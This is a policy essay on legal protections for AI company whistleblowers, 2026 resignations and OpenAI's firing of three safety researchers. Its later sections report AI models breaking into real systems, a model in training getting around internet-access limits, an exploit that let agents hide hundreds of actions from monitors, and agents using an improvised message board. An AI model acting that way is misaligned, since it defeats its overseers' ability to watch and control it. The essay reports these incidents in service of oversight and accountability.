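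New York's general whistleblower law is stronger than California's in two ways. LawAI explains that it covers contractors as well as employees, and that it protects reports of a danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. When the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, New York staff will also be able to cite a specific AI safety statute. Illinois has a frontier safety law, according to Saxena, as well as the general danger standard described above. These states' general laws may matter more to AI employees than any AI-specific whistleblower clause, though far more of those employees work in California.

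Utah's HB 286, a frontier AI bill considered in 2026, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and given whistleblowers a right to sue. It cleared a House committee without dissent. It died in the Senate after the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House objected to the bill as a whole, so the letter doesn't show that it opposes whistleblower protection.

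A federal law could also remove some of the state duties whose violations whistleblowers can report. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar states from imposing duties on developers in areas such as risk transparency and incident reporting, though a revision proposed in November would let more protective state laws stand. If Congress cancelled SB 53's duty to follow a framework without replacing it, section 1102.5 would lose most of its value to employees who report broken safety promises. Employees would lose little if Congress imposed the same duty itself, because section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law.

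### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas. Since 2 August 2026, those areas have included the AI Act.

The Directive covers far more people than any of the American laws. It protects employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed contractors, volunteers, board members and people who work for a company's contractors or suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of a report, and organisations connected to the whistleblower through work. An AI developer could therefore be retaliating under the Directive if it cancelled a testing firm's contract because one of the firm's employees had reported the developer.

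To be protected, a whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. A breach can be conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as well as conduct that is plainly unlawful, which helps employees who report broken commitments. A company that ignores its safety framework does not automatically violate the AI Act, even if it signed the Code of Practice. But the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and an employee could reasonably argue that a developer that skipped its own safeguards had failed to do so.

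People may report inside the company or go directly to an authority. They may also go public if the authority fails to act in time or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. No American law discussed here allows them to go public in this way. Once a person shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason. Compensation and penalties are set by national law, so they vary between countries.

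The European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and staff can exchange messages with the reporter through a secure inbox. For the channel's first eight months, the Directive did not protect people who used it to report breaches of the AI Act. Ganz and Koch note that the Directive requires an acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. Those deadlines apply to national authorities, but it is less clear that they bind the AI Office.

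The Directive's main weakness for this purpose is that most frontier AI staff work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, which may investigate because the AI Act covers models that American companies sell in Europe. But if the company fires the engineer, European employment law will probably not protect them.

British law matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and other developers have offices there. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects "workers", who include employees, agency staff and some contractors, but not the genuinely self-employed. Workers may report a criminal offence, a failure to comply with a legal obligation, or a danger to anyone's health or safety, as long as they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. The danger does not have to be illegal or reach a minimum scale, so a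 DeepMind employee in London can report some dangers that a colleague in California cannot.

Workers can report to their employer or to an official body on a government list, and in more limited circumstances to the press. The list consists mainly of regulators for particular subjects, such as data protection and workplace safety, so a worker concerned about an AI model's capabilities may have no obvious body to report to. The test for dismissal is also harder to meet than California's, because the disclosure has to be the main reason for the dismissal and not just a contributing one. However, compensation is uncapped, and a tribunal can order the employer to keep paying a dismissed worker until the hearing if the worker applies within seven days of losing their job.

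### One disclosure by four people

Suppose a large frontier developer in California promises, in its framework under SB 53, to monitor its AI agents during dangerous tests. It then runs several tests without monitoring. Nobody is hurt. Four people who work in California learn of this and report it confidentially to the state attorney general. The table shows whether the law would protect each of them from retaliation.

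| | Section 1102.5 | SB 53's whistleblower sections | Federal securities law | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-team employee | Yes | Yes | No, unless they also report investor fraud to a federal agency | Only if the lapse left a serious danger without a proper response, or broke federal law |
| Another engineer | Yes | Probably not, unless the job includes managing such risks | Same as above | Same as above |
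| Self-employed contractor | No, unless a court treats them as an employee | No, with the same exception | Doubtful | Same as above |
| Outside evaluator's employee | Probably, but only against the evaluator | No | Possibly, if the developer is publicly traded and they also report investor fraud | Same conditions, and probably only against the evaluator |

The risk-team employee and the engineer both have good claims because SB 53 is linked to section 1102.5. The engineer has more reason to be careful about including technical details, since only the risk-team employee can also rely on sections without a trade-secret exception.

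The contractor has seen the same evidence but has almost no protection today. Developers often use contractors to attack models in search of weaknesses, so the law leaves out people who are likely to notice a missing safeguard. The federal bill would help contractors, but its condition about danger could defeat the claim. Tests without monitoring might create a serious danger or might be harmless, and a contractor with a narrow assignment may not know which.

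Section 1102.5 protects employees who report "a violation" and does not require that their own employer committed it, so the evaluator probably could not fire an employee for reporting the developer. But the developer, which is not the employee's employer, could stop giving the evaluator access to its models, and neither section 1102.5 nor the federal bill clearly prevents that. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the bill to anyone who has access to a private AI system under a written agreement. Without such a change, an evaluator might discourage its staff from reporting because it could lose the access it needs for its work.

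The Directive would cover all four if they worked in the EU, reported to the competent authority there, and had reasonable grounds to believe that the lack of monitoring breached the AI Act.

The answers would also change if the promise appeared only in a voluntary policy. The first two people would then have to show reasonable cause to believe that the company had misled the public or broken some other law. A company can therefore reduce its employees' protection by moving a detailed promise from its SB 53 framework to another document.

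### Whether the law should protect reports of policy breaches

Lawmakers could close this gap by protecting anyone who reports that a developer has broken a published safety commitment, whether or not a law required the company to keep it.

One reason to do so is that technology changes faster than law. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999. By the time courts had settled whether its practices were legal, newer services were using slightly different technology, and the argument started again. AI companies often write rules for a new danger years before any legislature does, so their policies may be the only standard available when an employee notices a problem.

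A written promise is also easier to apply than a general standard of danger. An employee may not know whether an unmonitored test could kill 50 people, but they can know that the company promised monitoring and did not provide it. The protection would place few burdens on companies. They would have to avoid punishing people who told the government about a broken promise, but they would not have to change their policies or delay a release.

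The most serious objection is that companies would promise less. If every sentence in a safety policy could support a retaliation claim, lawyers would have another reason to weaken firm promises with phrases like "where appropriate". A careful company that published detailed commitments would face more claims than one that published almost nothing. SB 53 already creates some of this pressure, and Anthropic's thin compliance framework suggests the concern is realistic.

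Employers also worry about opportunistic reports. Large companies often break minor internal rules, and an employee who expected to lose their job could report a late document to make dismissal harder. Lawmakers could limit this by protecting only reports about commitments that concern severe harm.

The recipient may also be unable to act. LawAI observes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has violated a law. An employee might take a considerable risk to submit a report about a voluntary promise, and the office could only keep it on file. The information could still help the office spot a pattern of deception or persuade legislators to act, but that is a smaller benefit than stopping a dangerous test.

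A general danger standard like the ones in New York and Illinois avoids the worst of these problems. It gives companies no reason to weaken their promises, because the protection does not depend on what they promised, and it covers staff at companies that promised nothing. But employees have to judge how serious a danger is. The best law would probably protect confidential reports of any substantial danger and let an employee use the breach of a published safety commitment as evidence that their concern was reasonable. A company could still weaken its promises, but its employees would remain protected.

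## Going public through the press, open letters and testimony

American whistleblower laws mostly don't protect people who take their concerns to a newspaper, but insiders at AI companies go public anyway. Some have already told their managers and seen nothing change, and some worry about dangers that no agency has the power to address. Others want to change public opinion, which a confidential report can't do.

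### Choosing how to speak

Anonymous sources are safe only as long as the company fails to identify them. Anonymity also makes a claim harder to judge, because readers can't tell what the source was in a position to know.

People who resign before going public no longer risk dismissal, but their knowledge goes out of date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, testified about the industry in October 2026. According to the OhmyNews article *"AI 인류 장악 확률 33%"... 이조차 낙관적이라는 연구원의 증언*, he drew partly on what friends at OpenAI and Anthropic tell him. He also quoted a current OpenAI researcher who admitted to barely looking at raw code any more.

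A few people criticise their employer under their own names and stay in their jobs. In September 2026 two Anthropic team leaders, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with a departing colleague that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Marks added that he was posting in a personal capacity. Both men described beliefs and unsolved research problems rather than confidential documents, which probably made speaking out safer. Staff may have less freedom in official publications. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI researchers who tried to publish work on the risks of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond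 to the magazine.

A reporter can check documents and demand an answer from the company, but also decides what to print. The signatories of an open letter choose their own words and share the risk, although wording that everyone will sign tends to be general.

Employees have more legal protection when they testify to legislators than when they go to the press or sign an open letter. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects an employee who testifies before a public body holding an inquiry, but only if the testimony is about suspected violations of law. The section would not protect a researcher who testified that superintelligence might kill everyone but alleged no violation.

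### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signatory who still worked at a frontier developer. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

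The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak duties to share it. Staff could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stopped them, and ordinary whistleblower laws covered illegal conduct when many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits.
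2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

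The fourth principle is the most demanding, and the signatories limited it. They accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous channel, once one exists. But they did not say who decides whether a channel is adequate or has failed, and an employee and a company would probably disagree about that.

No frontier developer appears to have publicly adopted all four principles, and only the first two have made much visible progress. OpenAI and Anthropic had both begun to drop non-disparagement clauses before the letter appeared, so the letter did not start that change. Both companies now accept anonymous reports, but the signatories wanted a channel that also reached regulators and an outside body. Some Anthropic staff evidently feel able to criticise AI developers in public, which fits the third principle but falls short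 of a promise to allow such criticism. No company is known to have adopted the fourth principle.

Through SB 53, California's legislators have since partly met the letter's complaint about dangers that break no law.

One of the signatories, William Saunders, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2024. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. OpenAI had pledged to the White House in 2023 to protect its model weights. It has since answered similar accounts from other staff by saying that it invests heavily in security.

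Open letters have since become much larger. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed one calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development, according to Nolan. They asked for a new policy and did not report that anyone had broken an existing one.

### Four departures in 2026

Four researchers attracted wide attention in 2026 by explaining publicly why they had left their companies. To follow up, a regulator or journalist would need to know which commitment the company had broken and how the researcher knew. None of the four gave both pieces of information in full.

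| | Former role | Specific commitment | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoë Hitzig (February) | Researcher at OpenAI | Its principles on advertising and engagement | Second-hand and inconclusive |
| Mrinank Sharma (February) | Led safeguards research at Anthropic | None | None |
| Jacob Coxon (September) | Trained models at OpenAI, then Anthropic | None | None, though colleagues confirmed some of what he said |
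| David Robinson (October) | Led safety transparency work at OpenAI | None that he accused OpenAI of breaking | Specific failures of safety controls, already public |

#### Zoë Hitzig

Hitzig resigned the week OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for the New York Times, which DT Next republished, she wrote that the company had promised to label ads clearly, put them below answers and not let them influence responses. She expected the first ads to follow these rules but worried that later ones wouldn't, because advertising would give OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules". According to Gizmodo, she also believed OpenAI's promise to keep conversations private from advertisers, but only for now.

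Hitzig suggested only one present breach. She wrote that OpenAI's principles forbid it to optimise engagement *solely* to earn more advertising revenue, and that the company reportedly optimises for daily active users anyway. Both could be true without a breach, because a company may want more daily users for other reasons. Gizmodo describes the promise more broadly, as a statement that OpenAI does not optimise ChatGPT to maximise engagement. The same conduct would look much worse under that wording. Hitzig did not say that she had seen the practice herself, so an investigator would have had to start from the press reports she relied on.

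She also proposed remedies, such as an independent board with binding authority over the use of conversations for advertising. The essay has led to no known investigation or change in OpenAI's rules.

#### Mrinank Sharma

Sharma resigned from Anthropic in the same week. In his letter he warned that the "world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI and bioterrorism, and said he planned to study poetry. The closest he came to a complaint was that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics".

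Later in the month of Sharma's letter, Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause development if safeguards weren't ready. No public evidence connects the two events, and readers of the letter couldn't tell whether Sharma was worried about that change, something else at Anthropic, or the world in general. The letter drew press coverage but had little other effect.

#### Jacob Coxon

Coxon had worked on training models for three years, mostly at OpenAI and for the last few months at Anthropic. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he told the Wall Street Journal he had raised his concerns with managers at Anthropic and considered moving to safety work there before he left. On 8 September he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". According to AP, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

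Coxon accused the companies of recklessness, not of breaking a promise. Others could check one of his claims, that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger largely supported him, putting the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Marks wrote that concern rises with seniority. Their support made his account of what staff believe more credible, but it doesn't show that the belief is correct or that either company departed from its safety policy.

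The political response was still far larger than for the other three. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the posts "highly concerning", and Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called them "exhibit number 739" for passing a bill on AI kill switches, according to International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special House session. Mint's *‘They want to slow down’* reports that two more safety researchers, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google, resigned within days. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill.

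Coxon had limited control over how politicians used his warning. In a television interview that Sunday, he said kill switches would soon be obsolete and that Congress should let the laboratories regulate themselves while it worked on a longer-term plan. Both positions conflicted with what some of his new allies wanted.

Coxon's timing probably helped. Sharma, also from Anthropic and also vague, had spoken before models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real systems that summer. By September the public had seen evidence of a problem, and Coxon gave politicians a reason to talk about it.

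#### David Robinson

Robinson was the best placed of the four to judge whether OpenAI had kept its commitments. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for twelve major model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He announced his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October.

His essay contained more evidence than the other statements. He cited the Hugging Face break-in and a later failure in which a model in training got around limits on its internet access. Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026) reports that the monitoring system was supposed to shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff. OpenAI had already disclosed both incidents.

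But Robinson did not compare these failures with the text he had helped to write. He said the discussion needed to go deeper than specific rules or new laws, to the culture of a company that "sprints from one launch to the next". *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to adopt the backups and slow planning of nuclear power plants. He may be right that culture is the underlying problem, since a company that follows a weak framework perfectly can still be dangerous. But a complaint that the culture is broken gives an attorney general nothing to enforce, and few people could have said with more authority than Robinson whether particular safeguards met the framework.

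OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had shelved a model launch that same week after the model failed its safety tests. This partly supports the company's answer, but one shelved launch is weak evidence about the twelve launches that Robinson worked on.

### Testimony in New York

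None of the four appears to have testified before Congress, but Coxon testified before the New York City Council on 5 October 2026 at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, joined remotely.

Coxon again spoke mostly in general terms, telling the council that "we do not know how to control any AI system yet". He also cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example, saying it would have been a federal felony if a human had done it. The council was considering a bill to give whistleblowers a share of the penalties resulting from their reports, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. This would offset some of the salary and shares that a whistleblower may lose, but someone in Coxon's position would receive nothing, because a general warning doesn't lead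 to a penalty.

The hearing also made companies answer questions in public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it might subpoena them. SpaceX's AI unit did not comply, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena against it.

The answers were of mixed value. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said that even a 1% chance of catastrophe was not "remotely acceptable". Dugan reported in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that, when asked about researchers OpenAI had recently fired, Dwyer said she had not been involved in the decision but that the company had strong policies against retaliation. A company can choose a witness who doesn't know the awkward facts, but what the witness says becomes another public statement that staff and regulators can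 later compare with the company's records.

### How journalists check inside information

Many reporters publish a contact on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, so that sources can reach them without using their employer's systems. The two sides should agree on terms before the source reveals anything. A source who speaks on the record accepts that the reporter will name them. A source who speaks on background usually lets the reporter use the information without naming them, and the reporter normally won't publish what a source says off the record. People interpret these phrases differently, so it is safer to spell out what the reporter may print.

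The reporter then asks how the source knows and looks for a document or a second person with separate access. Two people who heard the same rumour in the same meeting count as one source. Documents are better evidence than memories because readers can compare the wording with what the company promised. For example, when OpenAI's chief executive denied knowing about the company's exit terms, Vox obtained papers with his signature. Finally, the reporter puts the findings to the company, which may deny them, explain them or confirm that a document is real.

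#### The computing power for superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power, but gave no figure.

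The New Yorker found that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

The two percentages may not be comparable. OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, while the reported 1% to 2% may be a share of a growing total. For 2% of that total to equal the promised 20%, OpenAI's computing power would have had to grow tenfold during the roughly ten months that the team existed, which seems very unlikely.

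OpenAI could also argue that it had until 2027 to provide the rest of the computing power, but it disbanded the team in May 2024. It broke the promise unless it gave the remainder to other work on the same problem. Outsiders can't check that because OpenAI has not published the figures.

#### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out how its chatbots could behave. The rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. A spokesman said the examples were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, which prohibited content that sexualised children. He said Meta had removed them.

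Meta made that change after Reuters sent its questions, so the questions had an effect before the story appeared. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation the day after publication.

The evidence in the Meta case was stronger than in the superalignment case, because nobody had to trust an anonymous source's account of the document. The case also showed how little outsiders can learn from public material. Wang and colleagues had used such material and given Meta the point for protecting children. The document showed that Meta's rules permitted chatbots to have such conversations with children, but not how often they did.

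Even when anonymous reporting is accurate, readers have to trust the publication's methods and motives. Some publishers do business with the companies they cover. The Wall Street Journal disclosed in its account of the New York hearing that its owner, News Corp, has a content-licensing partnership with OpenAI.

### Objections to public warnings

Critics complain that insiders who go public are vague. Confidentiality agreements, the usual defense, only partly justify this, because the companies' promises are public. Hitzig could quote OpenAI's advertising principles without revealing anything secret, and Robinson could describe failures that OpenAI had already disclosed. An insider who can't publish the evidence can still name the commitment, say whether they saw the conduct themselves and tell a regulator the rest. But someone who thinks an entire industry is reckless may have no breach to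 report. Their warning belongs in a debate about new laws, and it is a mistake to judge it as a failed accusation.

Sceptics also suspect that such warnings are marketing, because a company's product sounds more powerful when its own staff fear it. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt" and said that executives soften their language in public and express more fear in private. The suspicion is reasonable when a company promotes the dangers of its own products before a share sale, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public that autumn. It is less plausible when a former employee accuses the company of irresponsibility and asks colleagues to consider whether to keep working there.

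Money can influence departing employees in other ways. After Robinson's essay, some online commentators demanded that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and have sold, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Another joked that people speak freely once they have made enough money. There is some truth in this, but people who wait until they can afford to speak may still be right, even if they speak late. Disclosure would still be useful. Kokotajlo's warning, for example, carried more weight because people knew how much he had expected to lose.

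Another accusation is that the resignations are part of a coordinated campaign to create distrust of AI and encourage government intervention. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports that the people accused deny it. Robinson hired a public relations firm, Spitfire Strategies, to handle the attention, but said that the decision to speak was entirely his own. Coxon met Kokotajlo before he resigned. Neither fact is very suspicious, because a person about to criticise a huge company has good reason to seek advice, and help with publicity doesn't affect whether a monitoring system failed.

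The concern about trade secrets is more serious, and the Right to Warn letter accepted much of it. The public statements of 2026 mostly avoided the problem by relying on opinions and published facts. The difficult cases involve unpublished technical information. Joshua Achiam, who left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July 2026, wrote that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. He was commenting on the three researchers whom OpenAI had fired for mishandling sensitive information, and who later defended themselves in an open letter. But he also argued that the kind of information they had shared mattered a great deal, and that OpenAI had not disclosed enough for anyone to judge whether the dismissals were justified.

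## Talking to outside evaluators, and the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

An employee with a safety concern can sometimes take it to an outside evaluator, an independent organisation that a developer lets test its models or review its safety practices. The law probably doesn't protect these conversations, though they seem safer than talking to a journalist because the evaluator has the company's permission to be there and has agreed to keep its secrets. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom say the company objected to how they dealt with outside safety groups.

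### What evaluators see and what they may publish

Evaluators usually test a model shortly before its release. Some argue that these tests miss behaviour that appears during training or when staff use the model internally, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). They therefore also want to study a company's internal records.

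A company that shows an evaluator its records usually keeps some control over what the evaluator publishes. If the evaluator sees everything the company removes, it can at least tell readers whether the gaps matter. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

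OpenAI allowed less in a pilot that began in July 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher for three weeks to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Both researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but only with an escort and on devices that stayed in the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

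OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the redacted material on their own. The company said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this claim.

Evaluators also need staff to speak candidly, because they can't ask for records they don't know exist. For example, an OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents were using an improvised message board. An evaluator who arrived in June might have searched for weeks without finding this, but anyone on the team could have told them about it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots".

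METR's three investigators had little time for such searching when they looked into the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". They needed someone inside OpenAI to explain the records, and the company gave that job to Tomek Korbak.

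### How the dismissals happened

Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang all worked on safety at OpenAI. Before joining, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper, which Wang co-authored, urging companies to keep models' chains of thought readable. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out while working on a problem. The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal article, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

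While OpenAI was planning the METR inquiry, Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, to help analyse the logs. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal.

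Balesni was in touch with Greenblatt about a different matter, Greenblatt's draft proposal for companies to avoid designs that let models reason at length without writing down the steps. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.

METR published its findings in late August. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company began investigating the leak.

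Later that month, OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters.

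About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them. In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), three critics of the industry write that the company had signed a White House pledge to work with outside auditors two days earlier. That would put the firings on 1 October.

The company gave each of them a different explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him only that it was because of how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. According to her account in Financial Express, OpenAI had given her that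 access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it. She says she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being The Information's source and said they had not dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also said OpenAI had been developing its procedures for the Hugging Face investigation during the investigation. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they urged the company not to use the firings as a "pretext" for abandoning its work with outside auditors.

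OpenAI replied the next day that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It did not say what the breach was, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted. OpenAI denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns, said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and agreed with the letter about preserving the ability to monitor models.

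### What would settle the dispute

The two sides agree on much of the background. OpenAI assigned Korbak to work with METR, he used Signal, Wang had access to the executive's email, and all three had openly challenged the company on safety. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for this purpose, but that using the app was not the only reason for the firings. The two sides disagree about the questions in the table.

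| Question | OpenAI | The researchers | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they mishandle sensitive information? | Yes, according to its investigation | No, and they never shared confidential information outside the company | The investigation's report, any surviving messages, and the proposal as Greenblatt received it |
| Were the rules clear? | Yes | No, the rules for working with evaluators were still changing | The written rules on the date of each contact, and how OpenAI treated other staff who used Signal |
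| Why did OpenAI fire them? | They broke its trust | They had raised safety concerns and worked closely with outsiders | Messages between the people who made the decision |

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI had a motive unrelated to silencing critics, because someone had apparently leaked details of a closely guarded design. But the researchers had been raising concerns about that same design, so the leak investigation is hard to separate from the safety dispute. The deleted messages make this even harder, since they could have proved whether there was a breach.

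OpenAI's explanation is weakest for Wang. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the email access itself, and OpenAI has not said publicly what it did object to.

OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a fair reason not to publish the details. But that practice doesn't explain why the researchers have no written account of what they did. According to KJZZ, Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them directly with any specific concerns.

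### Whether talking to an evaluator is a protected disclosure

California law probably doesn't protect an employee who talks to an outside evaluator, even if the employer authorised the conversation. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers reports to the government and to certain people inside the company. SB 53 doesn't add outside evaluators, and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act wouldn't either. The section does cover reports to a colleague with authority to investigate, and a lawyer could argue that an evaluator whom the company has asked to investigate is close to that. But the statute refers to another employee, and having a company laptop doesn't make an evaluator an employee.

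The three might have better claims based on what they said inside OpenAI. Korbak told colleagues about the limits on METR's access, and Balesni discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. Section 1102.5 could apply if either had reasonable cause to believe he was reporting a violation of law. But no law clearly forbids a developer from building a model that is harder to monitor. SB 53 protects some reports of dangers even when no law has been broken, though its strict conditions might exclude theirs.

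An employee who believes the company is breaking the law can therefore reduce the risk by also reporting it to a manager with the right authority or to the attorney general. The law would protect that report even if it did not protect the conversation with the evaluator. The company could still argue that it fired the person only for what they told the evaluator.

Legislators could add authorised evaluators to the list of permitted recipients. Staff would be more willing to talk, and few secrets would be at risk because the evaluators have already agreed to confidentiality. However, a company that invites evaluators voluntarily might respond by inviting fewer of them or letting them meet fewer employees. The change would work better alongside a law that requires outside evaluation.

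No lawsuit or other legal claim by the three researchers appears to have become public by early December. A claim would matter beyond their own cases, because a court could order OpenAI to produce much of the missing evidence.

Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions on 29 October and requested answers by 13 November. According to Constantin, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to fire people who share safety information. No answer appears to be public, though OpenAI may have replied privately. A letter from individual members, unlike a committee subpoena, does not compel a company to answer.

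### The access terms of Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies announced broader access for evaluators that autumn. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, and on 12 September Sam Altman called "employee-like access" a great idea and said OpenAI would follow. The terms they later published differ considerably.

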